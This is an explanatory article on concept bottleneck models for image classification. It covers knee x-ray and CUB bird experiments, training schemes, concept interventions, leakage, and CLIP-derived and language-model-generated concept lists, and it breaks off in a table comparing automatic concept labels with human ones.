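# Concept bottleneck models and hierarchical concept discovery in image classification

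## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores the image on a list of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and check, such as "bone spur" or "striped chest". It then computes the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the design, and its leading example is a knee x-ray. A radiologist is using a model to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, and it returns a high grade. She wants to know whether the model detected a bone spur, and whether the grade would fall if she ruled that the apparent spur was an artefact of the image.

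Most image classifiers are black-box networks, which developers train from image to label with no layer tied to named concepts. Such a network turns pixels into a grade through millions of learned numbers, and nobody has assigned any of them to bone spurs. A concept bottleneck model computes the grade from a few numbers, one of which represents "bone spur". A user can read that number, change it and see what happens to the grade.

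### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

Developers more commonly answer her question with a post-hoc explanation, leaving the black-box network unchanged and adding a second procedure to explain its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this cannot fully work. An explanation that matched the network on every input would be equivalent to the network, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell whether her case is one of those.

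Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may not be faithful, meaning that it may not state what those predictions depended on. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race that the model never used. Explanations of image classifiers often leave too much out. A saliency map shows which regions most affected the network's output, but not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the saliency maps showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

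Koh and colleagues also tested a post-hoc method that uses named concepts. They trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict each concept from the internal activations of finished black-box networks. On bird photographs, the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even if a probe accurately predicted "narrow joint space" from the activations, that would not show that the grade depends on it, and it is unclear how one would alter the activations to change that concept alone.

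People call a concept bottleneck model interpretable by construction because it calculates its output from the concept scores. The phrase covers only this second step, from concept scores to output. The part that turns pixels into concept scores is still a deep network, as opaque as any other. The radiologist can be certain that the "bone spur" score was used to calculate the grade, but not that bone spurs produced the score.

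### The two functions

Write x for the image, c for its list of k concept values and y for the label. The concept predictor g maps the image to k scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a label. The whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where the hat marks a prediction. The bottleneck is the narrow passage between the two functions. In the knee model, x is an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels and g(x) is ten numbers, and those ten numbers are all that f receives.

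This design is stricter than predicting concepts alongside the label. A multi-task network predicts both from shared internal features, so editing a concept doesn't change the label. A model that passes f both the concepts and the image responds to edits, but the image forms a side channel, a path to the label that bypasses the named concepts. Through this path, the model may still be using the concept that the user has just corrected.

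Building a bottleneck takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to k units and add a training penalty that pushes each unit's output towards the annotated value of one concept. Only the training images need concept annotations, because g predicts the concept scores for new images.

Researchers measure both a concept bottleneck model's task accuracy, which is how often it predicts the right label, and its concept accuracy, which is how often it predicts the individual concepts correctly. For the knee grades, which are numbers on a scale, they measure the size of the error instead. Both measures are needed because a model can name a bird's species correctly while getting its wing colour wrong. High concept accuracy can also be misleading, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues report that absent concepts outnumber present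 ones by about nine to one on average, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. Because of this imbalance, they gave the rarer "present" labels more weight in training.

The idea is older than the name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "eyeglasses" and "gray hair". A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used a layer of attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training images. Their dataset contained 50 animal classes described by 85 attributes.

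### Three ways to train it

Each training example has an image xᵢ, its concept values cᵢ and its label yᵢ. Let L_C measure the error on one concept and L_Y the error on the label. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

Independent training fits the two functions separately, and f learns from the true annotations:

- choose g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ )
- choose f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y( f(cᵢ), yᵢ )

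Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the scores that g produces:

- choose f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum:

- choose f and g to minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Independent training fits f to correct concept values, but at test time f receives g's imperfect predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as the drawback of the scheme that keeps concepts closest to their human meaning. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training f on g's predictions, so f can learn, for example, to discount a concept that g often gets wrong. Joint training also uses the label error to update g.

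The weight λ sets how far that reshaping may go. With a large λ the model pays heavily for concept scores that depart from the annotations, and in the limit joint training becomes sequential training. As λ shrinks towards zero the concept penalty vanishes and what remains is an ordinary black-box network that happens to have a narrow layer. In between, λ trades fidelity to the concepts against success on the label. Koh and colleagues picked the value that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The gap between those values is less dramatic than it looks, because the penalty is a sum over concepts: 112 bird concepts at 0.01 each carry a combined weight of about 1.1, and ten knee concepts at 1 carry a weight of 10. (The two tasks also use different error measures, so even this comparison is rough.)

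When concepts are yes-or-no, the schemes also differ in the inputs f trains on. The independent f trains on zeros and ones. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f receives g's raw scores, which can take any value and so can carry more information than a yes or no. This extra capacity is one source of leakage, which is information in the concept scores that helps predict the label but isn't part of what the concepts' names mean.

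### A worked example

Suppose a model uses three concept scores to decide between "severe" and "not severe", and f is linear. This means f multiplies each score by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight in f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
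| Hardened bone (sclerosis) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 |
| Total | | | 1.6 |

A total above zero means "severe". The logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns 1.6 into a probability of about 0.83. The contributions add up exactly to the total, so they fully explain the second step. Narrowed joint space had a lower score than bone spur but contributed the most because its weight is larger. If the radiologist decides that the spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0, the total falls to −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and the label changes to "not severe". Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

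With many classes, f has one row of weights per class and picks the class with the highest total. For 200 bird species and 112 concepts, that makes 22,400 weights, which is too many to read through, but the contributions to a single prediction are still easy to list. Reading a prediction as a sum of concept contributions also depends on f being linear. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) defines the model as having a linear f, but Koh and colleagues used one only for the birds. Their knee model uses a small three-layer network instead, so the effect of one concept can depend on the values of the others.

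### Knees and birds

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each point being one knee at one visit, and never divided a patient's images between the training and test sets. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of osteoarthritis severity on x-rays. The ten concepts are ordinal, meaning that radiologists grade them by degree. Four rate bone spurs and four rate sclerosis, on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone. The other two rate the narrowing of the joint space on each side. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the label, which makes the task unusually well suited to a bottleneck.

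The annotations are instance-level, meaning each image has its own, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. However, the study's radiologists rated most of the concepts only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. This made it nearly impossible to distinguish grades 0 and 1 using the concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged them, leaving four grades. They also dropped eight other concepts, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training data.

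The second dataset, CUB, has since become the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, collected 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species and labeled each with 312 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of 15 body parts. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, annotated each image's attributes, and different workers might describe the same species' belly as red or rufous.

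Koh and colleagues cleaned up this noise by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs carry the annotation "black wings", every crow photograph receives it. They then kept only the attributes that the vote assigned to at least ten species, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112. The resulting annotation is class-level, meaning that all images of a species have the same concept values.

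### The striped chest on a bird seen from behind

Suppose a species has 60 photographs, close to the CUB average, and annotators marked a striped chest in 40 of them. The majority vote sets "striped chest" to 1 for all 60, including one that shows the bird from behind with no chest in view. Although the label is correct for the species, it is false as a description of that photograph, and training penalises g whenever g fails to predict it.

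Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation has exceptions, because parts of a bird may be hidden and appearance can differ between the sexes and between young and adult birds, but they judged it mostly true for this dataset. Later researchers kept the voting procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends it, arguing that the original labels are too noisy and that voting improves overall performance, but warns that it may harm fairness in some cases.

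The exceptions are common. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the class-level labels with the original per-image annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the per-image annotations, since crowdworkers occasionally marked a tail or a belly in a picture that shows only a head. But agreement rose to just 84% when the comparison was limited to annotations that workers had marked as definite, so careless annotation cannot be the main cause. The vote erases real variation within a species and marks parts as present when the image doesn't show them.

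High concept accuracy on CUB therefore doesn't show that a model detects each concept in the image. A concept predictor that relied only on what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time. A predictor that identified the species from any cue and looked up that species' concept list would score 100%, even if it never checked the individual concepts. Saralajew and colleagues measured about 95% for a standard jointly trained model on class-level labels and about 80% for the same design on per-image labels. A model using only visible evidence for each concept could not reach 95% on class-level labels, so part of that accuracy must come from cues to the species.

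### CLIP: concept scores without annotators

Few datasets come with concept labels of either kind. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of training and evaluating concept bottleneck models to this scarcity. Many later methods avoid annotation by taking their concept scores from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

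CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The measure of how well they match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a made-up example with two-entry vectors, an image at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with the text "striped chest" at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with the text "red beak" at (1, 0).

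In training, CLIP receives a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every text j. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own text than to the others in the batch. A matching loss runs from texts to images, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step raised the similarity of 32,768 true pairings against roughly a billion false ones.

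The trained model can classify images without labelled examples. A user writes "A photo of a" followed by each class name and picks the text most similar to the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday object photographs, this gave 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million training labels. Replacing the class names with concept phrases yields a concept predictor. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) defines the score of concept j as the inner product of the image vector and the concept phrase's vector, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The inner product equals the cosine when both vectors have length one. Here g is CLIP plus a list of phrases, and only the label predictor needs training.

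Using CLIP instead of annotators saves a lot of labelling work, but it also greatly changes what a concept score means. An annotator records whether a concept is present, whereas CLIP was trained only to compare image-text pairings with one another, so its training sets no similarity threshold above which a striped chest counts as present. The score also depends on wording. Radford and colleagues note that "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and that the text network cannot tell which without context. They also found CLIP quite weak at specialised tasks, including detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. This is discouraging for medicine, where expert annotation costs the most and a substitute would be most welcome.

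Scores for related concepts are also correlated. On a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so the "tail" score is high even for photographs that show only a cat's face. The score reflects what cats usually have, whether or not the picture shows it. This is much the same error as with the bird seen from behind, although here it doesn't come from a majority vote.

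## Correcting a concept at test time

A high "tail" score for a photograph that shows only a cat's face is an error that anyone looking at the picture can spot. In a concept bottleneck model, that person can also fix it. Write S for the set of concepts she chooses to correct. The intervention builds a new concept vector c̃ with entries

- c̃ⱼ = cⱼ, the true value, if concept j is in S
- c̃ⱼ = gⱼ(x), the predicted score, if it isn't

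and recomputes the label as f(c̃). The same operation works on sub-concepts, such as "contains onions" under "contains vegetables", in models that have them. The concept predictor g doesn't run again and no weights change, so the correction applies to one image only. The next x-ray with a similar artefact will probably get a similar wrong score. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from its corrections.

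The invented knee model has weights of 2 for bone spur, 3 for narrowed joint space and 1 for hardened bone, and a constant of −2.5. A new x-ray gets scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for these concepts. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −0.7, which gives "severe" a probability of 0.33, so the label is "not severe". The radiologist sees that the joint space is plainly narrow and sets that score to 1. The total rises by 3 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.1 to 1.4, which raises the probability to 0.80 and changes the label to "severe". With a linear f, a correction changes the total by the concept's weight times the size of the correction.

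### The model's swelling and the patient's swelling

The radiologist's correction changed a number in the model, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case in which swelling correlates strongly with the arthritis grade but doesn't cause arthritis. If g misses the swelling and she corrects the score, the predicted grade will probably become more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis. But inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis. A large weight on swelling is therefore no reason to think that treating the swelling would treat the disease.

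She can also ask a counterfactual question about the model, such as whether the grade would have been lower with a swelling score of zero. Here she may enter a value she knows is false. The answer is exact for f, but it is not evidence of whether this patient's knee is swollen or what would happen if the swelling went down.

The word "intervention" can be confusing because researchers who study causation use it for changes to the world. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) warn against equating the two senses, and compare concept interventions to paying an expert for the true values of a few inputs. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a different operation, editing the image itself, for example by digitally enhancing the dots on a skin lesion until the concept predictor g detects them. Unlike a concept intervention, this edit runs g again, so it can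 show whether g responds to dots at all.

### The founding experiments

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions, using the test set's annotations in place of a human expert. For the knee images, they corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order, ranked by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grade on the validation images. Correcting only the top two cut the root mean square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

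The independently trained model gained the most from correction. Its error was slightly higher than that of the other two before any correction (0.435 against 0.418) but the lowest after all ten. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, which are what a fully corrected vector contains, while the other two had been trained on g's predictions. In a joint model with a very small concept weight (λ = 0.01), corrections slightly increased the error.

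Correcting concepts was more complicated for the bird images. The sequential and joint models pass raw scores to f, so there is no obvious number to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, assuming that an expert who names the wing colour answers every wing-colour question at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected in random order, and independent training again performed best. A joint model whose f received probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the raw-score version.

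The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and returns the majority-vote values for the correct species, which depend on the label the model is trying to predict. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that correcting every concept reduces the error to zero on the birds but leaves it at about 29% on SkinCon, a medical dataset of skin images. The SkinCon concepts probably leave out much of what determines the label. Corrections on SkinCon also increased the average error of sequential and joint models, whichever concepts were corrected first. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports errors that rise after several corrections, and attributes this to leakage.

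Hidden body parts caused another problem, because Koh and colleagues set a part's concepts to 0 when it wasn't visible. *A Closer Look* tested this practice on photographs for which g had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. If a black tern's wing is out of view, f gets a 0 for "black wing", the same input it would get if the wing were visible and not black.

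Majority voting can even cause an expert's accurate correction to push the model towards the wrong species. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and the vote labels them all black. For the white-bellied birds, *A Closer Look* found that an intervention reduces the error only when it changes the predicted colour to black.

Koh and colleagues took their knee results as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take careful human studies. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* has since tested the controls for correcting concepts with real users.

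### When the label has another source

These corrections work because f receives nothing except the concept scores. In a multi-task network they would leave the label unchanged.

A side channel causes a subtler failure. Developers often add one because the list of concepts is incomplete. It gives f extra numbers r, computed directly from the image, alongside the concept scores. Suppose r adds 1.2 to the knee model's total, largely because it also responds to a narrow joint space. If the radiologist decides that the joint space is normal and sets the concept to 0, the concept's contribution disappears but the 1.2 remains, so the total still includes evidence she rejected.

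*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) leaves the side channel fixed during interventions and tries to limit how much the model uses it. Training randomly switches off the entire channel, which encourages f to rely on the concepts, and a user can also switch it off at test time. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) measures the remaining dependence by the share of images whose predicted label stays the same without the channel. With 1,000 independently drawn test images, its statistical bound puts the estimate within 0.05 of the true share with a probability of almost 99%. But the score compares predictions made before any concept is corrected, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the channel won't interfere with a correction.

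A more direct test of whether a model uses its concepts is to enter wrong values as well as right ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both. A loss of accuracy after a wrong value therefore suggests that the model is using its concepts. The paper reports that models with better-aligned internal features gained more accuracy from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones.

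It's also possible to let the correction reach the side channel. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model the concept scores and the extra numbers as jointly normal variables with a learned covariance. For one concept, the rule is

shift in r = (covariance of r and the concept ÷ variance of the concept) × shift in the concept.

If the covariance were 0.5 and the variance 1.5, raising the concept's raw score by 3 would raise r by 1. The same calculation updates correlated concepts, so correcting a bird's breast colour can also change the score for the colour of its underparts. Marcou and colleagues cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22, and the concepts in a dataset of animals from 85 to 9. They report that their model was more accurate than competing concept models on these incomplete lists, and that corrections still worked.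 However, the covariance comes from training data, so a coincidental correlation could make a correction change values it shouldn't. Marcou and colleagues penalise dependencies during training to reduce this risk.

### Which concept to ask about first

Few experts will check 112 concepts for one photograph. *A Closer Look* compares several rules for choosing. The simplest of them, apart from picking at random, is to ask about the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where g is least certain. Another rule picks the concept whose answer would be expected to change the label's probabilities the most:

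sⱼ = (1 − ĉⱼ) · D(ŷ if cⱼ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉⱼ · D(ŷ if cⱼ = 1 ‖ ŷ),

where ĉⱼ is the predicted score and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the knee example above, before any correction, the two rules disagree:

| Concept | Score | Probability of "severe" if absent | Probability of "severe" if present | Expected change sⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
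| Bone spur | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Hardened bone | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The uncertainty rule picks hardened bone, although neither answer would bring the probability above one half. The expected-change rule picks narrowed joint space.

Choosing concepts by uncertainty nevertheless worked very well on the birds, halving the error with 12 corrections, while random choice needed 43. On SkinCon the expected-change rule led, but by a smaller margin over random choice. It also takes more computation, 2k + 2 runs of f for k concepts, or 226 for the birds, though this is a small expense compared with an expert's time. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult ones get more, worked better than giving every image the same number.

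Correcting concepts in a fixed order is simpler. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the concepts once, favouring those that are informative about the label and not redundant with each other, and reports needing a tenth as many corrections as unordered baselines. The method also trains separate label predictors for different numbers of concepts. After 16 corrections, the predictor for 16 concepts reached 88.7% accuracy, while the one for all 112 reached 83.0%. The larger predictor receives a mix of corrected yes-or-no values and uncorrected fractional scores, which differs from its training inputs.

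Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address that mismatch by including corrections in training. Their model represents each concept as a vector, called a concept embedding, instead of a single score. It computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent" and mixes them according to the predicted probability. After a correction, it uses only the vector that matches the corrected value. Each training step starts with some concepts already corrected, then a learned policy chooses more, one at a time. The policy learns to imitate an oracle that uses the correct label to pick the most helpful correction. The loss penalises a wrong label after T corrections 1.1ᵀ times as heavily as a wrong label before them.

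On images of birds and faces, correcting about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, improved this model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. After many corrections, it did better with randomly chosen concepts than an embedding model without this training did with concepts chosen by the oracle. Training a model to use corrections can evidently matter more than choosing the best concepts to correct. The drawback is more leakage, since the vectors can carry other information about the image even after a correction. The model also responds more strongly to malicious corrections.

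### Experts who are wrong or expensive

All of these selection rules assume that the expert is right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption. They give every concept and the label an extra possible output, "defer", which passes the question to a person. A wrong answer costs 1, whether it comes from the model or the person, and each deferral costs an additional λ (unrelated to the λ of joint training). Deferring therefore pays when

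P(model wrong) > λ + P(person wrong).

If the model is wrong about bone spurs 30% of the time on x-rays like this one and the radiologist is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worthwhile at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.25. The system estimates these error rates from examples that include people's answers, so it can learn where people tend to make mistakes.

On synthetic data with perfect experts, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the share of labels that the model predicted itself from about 30% to 83%. Deferral also helps when the concepts don't determine the label. On a set of everyday photographs whose concepts don't distinguish deer from cats, the system reached 98.4% accuracy with no penalty for deferring, and still predicted about 82% of the labels itself. At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

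On the bird images, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible people using the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded, and found no advantage in deferring concepts to them. Deferring could still help in individual cases. For one photograph of a sparrow, the system deferred five of the 112 concepts, including the colour of underparts behind blades of grass and features of a back that was barely visible. The simulated person's imperfect answers still corrected the species prediction. The method assumes a single expert and applies the same penalty for deferring a concept as for deferring the label, though checking a wing colour should be easier than naming a species.

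Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work a model saves as the share of cases it settles at a required accuracy, minus the average share of concepts that an expert has to check. In one of their test tasks, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If the model settles 40% of boards after an expert checks an average of 2.7 concepts per board, it saves 40% − 10% = 30% of the work. Small concept errors add up in this task. A model that gets each concept wrong independently 1% of the time would reject about 24% of valid boards.

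### Low concept error is not enough

Koh and colleagues argue that interventions are valid to the extent that predicted concepts align with true ones, and that concept accuracy on held-out images can estimate this alignment. But their results show that concept accuracy can't predict how much corrections will help. When they replaced the three-layer f in the knee model with a linear one, interventions became less effective for reasons they could not explain, even though concept error was the same for the independent and sequential models.

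In a footnote, they concede the deeper problem that the held-out images may share the training set's spurious correlations. For example, a hospital might put a metal marker on most x-rays of patients with suspected bone spurs. A concept predictor that detects the marker will score well on "bone spur" in training and equally well on validation images from the same hospital, but it will miss the spurs at a hospital that doesn't use markers.

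Koh and colleagues built a bird dataset that breaks such a correlation. They pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models got about 7% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% on the ordinary photographs. The backgrounds may not account for the whole increase, because the pasted images may also be harder for other reasons.

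A radiologist at the second hospital could still correct the missed spurs. If f was trained independently, the true value is the right kind of input for it, whatever caused g's error. With joint training, f may have learned a weight for "bone spur" that suits the marker, and it would then apply that wrong weight to the corrected value. Under either scheme, her counterfactual questions get misleading answers. At the first hospital, "the grade would fall without the bone spur" would mean that it would fall without the marker. Detecting this requires measuring concept error on x-rays where spurs and markers don't occur together.

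## Where the concepts come from

Measuring concept error on x-rays that show a bone spur or a marker but not both requires true labels for "bone spur", which few datasets have. Developers get their concepts in three ways: paying people to annotate images, having a language model write phrases for a vision-language model to score, or searching a trained network for features and naming them afterwards. The choice determines which people or models developers rely on for the match between a concept's score and its name.

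Human annotators decide which concepts are present in each image, and a developer can test a model's concept scores against their labels on held-out images. Majority voting makes this test less reliable on the bird photographs, but the original per-image labels are still available, so a developer can measure the error it introduces.

Cost is the obvious drawback. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the list may also be wrong for the task, because concepts chosen in advance may predict the label poorly or the available images may not be enough to learn them. Experts may also not know every useful concept. De Santis and colleagues give the example of researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and then taught them to grandmasters.

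### Concept vectors on a frozen network

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in 2023, need only some example images for each concept. They start from a finished black-box network and leave its weights alone. For the concept "striped", the procedure is:

1. Collect images with stripes and images without. They can come from another dataset.
2. Run both sets through the frozen network and record the activations a, the vector of numbers it computes just before its final layer.
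3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weight vector v, the concept activation vector, points from "not striped" towards "striped".
4. Score a new image by how far its activations reach along that direction: (a · v) / (v · v).
5. Repeat for every concept, then fit a sparse linear label predictor, one with mostly zero weights, on the scores.

If v is (3, 4), an image with activations (5, 5) scores 35/25 = 1.4, and one with activations (4, −3) scores 0.

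The name is slightly misleading, because the result is a new classifier and not a post-hoc explanation of the old one. Unlike the output of the networks that Koh and colleagues probed, its output does depend on the concept scores, because the label predictor receives nothing else. (Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a version with a side channel, which recovers some accuracy and gives up this property.)

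Whether v matches its name depends on the example images someone picks. If every striped example is a zebra on grass, v may point partly towards grass, and none of the later steps would reveal it. When the frozen network is CLIP, the text vector for "striped" can replace v. Nobody then has to collect examples, but the match between the vector and its name depends on CLIP.

### Label-free models: a list from a language model

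Label-free concept bottleneck models (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) extend this saving to networks other than CLIP. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the label-free method as a baseline and describes its steps.

A language model generates the concepts from three prompts about each class, one for its important features, one for the things commonly seen around it and one for the broader categories it belongs to.

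The method deletes phrases that are too long, that are too similar to a class name or another phrase, or that CLIP never matches strongly with the training images.

**Align.** A new linear layer turns the frozen network's activations into one score per phrase. For each phrase, let p be the list of CLIP's scores over the training images and q the list of the new layer's scores, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

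sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry. Cubing makes the clearest cases count most. An image two standard deviations above the mean on both lists adds 64 to the numerator, and an image one standard deviation above adds 1. A further filter removes phrases whose CLIP scores the layer can't reproduce well.

**Fit.** A sparse linear label predictor learns from the scores, with a target of 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

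No person checks the scores against the images. The language model determines which phrases count as relevant to a class, and CLIP's score is the only evidence that a phrase applies to a particular image. Alignment makes the layer match CLIP's scores, including the wrong ones. If CLIP gives "tail" a high score for a photograph of a cat's face, a perfectly aligned layer will too.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) also found a structural weakness. The alignment layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W₁, and the label predictor multiplies the result by W₂, which gives W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a. A single matrix unrelated to the concepts could therefore compute the same result, and Tapli and colleagues report that replacing the concepts with random strings barely reduced accuracy. The concepts can still matter when the list is short or W₂ is very sparse,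 because either condition restricts which matrices the product can form.

### Concepts that no pixel shows

Language models describe the class, including much that isn't visible in photographs. De Santis and colleagues found that generated lists for skin lesions often contained non-visual concepts, such as "warm to the touch", or things missing from the dataset, such as "medical report". CLIP still gives each of these phrases a similarity score, as it does for any text.

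A language model prompted for features that distinguish a Labrador might well produce "average life-span 11-15 years" or "easy to care for". A photograph can't show how long a dog will live, but the life-span phrase could still get a high score for one. The phrase's vector might lie close to texts about dogs in general, or to texts about certain breeds whose web pages mention life-span. The score might also reflect size, if the larger breeds in the training images have shorter lives. All of these give the label predictor usable information, so the score can improve accuracy, and the phrase may even be true of the breed.

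But the explanation is circular. A model can infer the life-span from an image only by using the breed or the visual cues that identify it. If it outputs "Labrador, because it lives 11 to 15 years", it has used an estimate of the breed to predict the breed, and the explanation leaves out the cues that mattered, such as the shape of the head. Users can't usefully correct the life-span either, because they would already need to know the breed to look it up.

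"Warm to the touch" differs because a doctor can feel the patient's skin without knowing the diagnosis. Her corrected value could therefore add information, even though the predicted score was never evidence of warmth. The usefulness of an intervention depends on whether someone can find out the concept's value without already knowing the label.

Some concepts come close to naming the class. De Santis and colleagues show a melanoma that a variant of VLG-CBM classified with "cancer" as the largest contribution. VLG-CBM also starts from a language model's list, but it gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries. A label-free model recognised a bridegroom partly from the concept "groom", despite the filter against phrases that resemble class names. The VLG-CBM variant identified a great grey shrike partly from the absence of a "large black spider".

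Tapli and colleagues nevertheless defend lists written in advance. They argue that methods restricted to visible features miss context and abstract relations, and that a haematologist should be able to specify the features a model uses to sort blood cells. This is a fair point about some phrases. The label-free model's reasons for "bridegroom" also included "waiting at the altar". A viewer can check that interpretation of the scene against the picture, but can't check a life-span that way.

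### How well automatic labels match human ones

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared automatic concept labels with human or built-in reference labels on three datasets. The automatic labels came from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The researchers gave every model the vocabulary of the reference labels, so a poor choice of concepts can't explain disagreements with those labels. Precision falls when a model marks concepts that aren't in the reference labels, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are.

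| Labelling model | Synthetic 3D shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | Birds (CUB): precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
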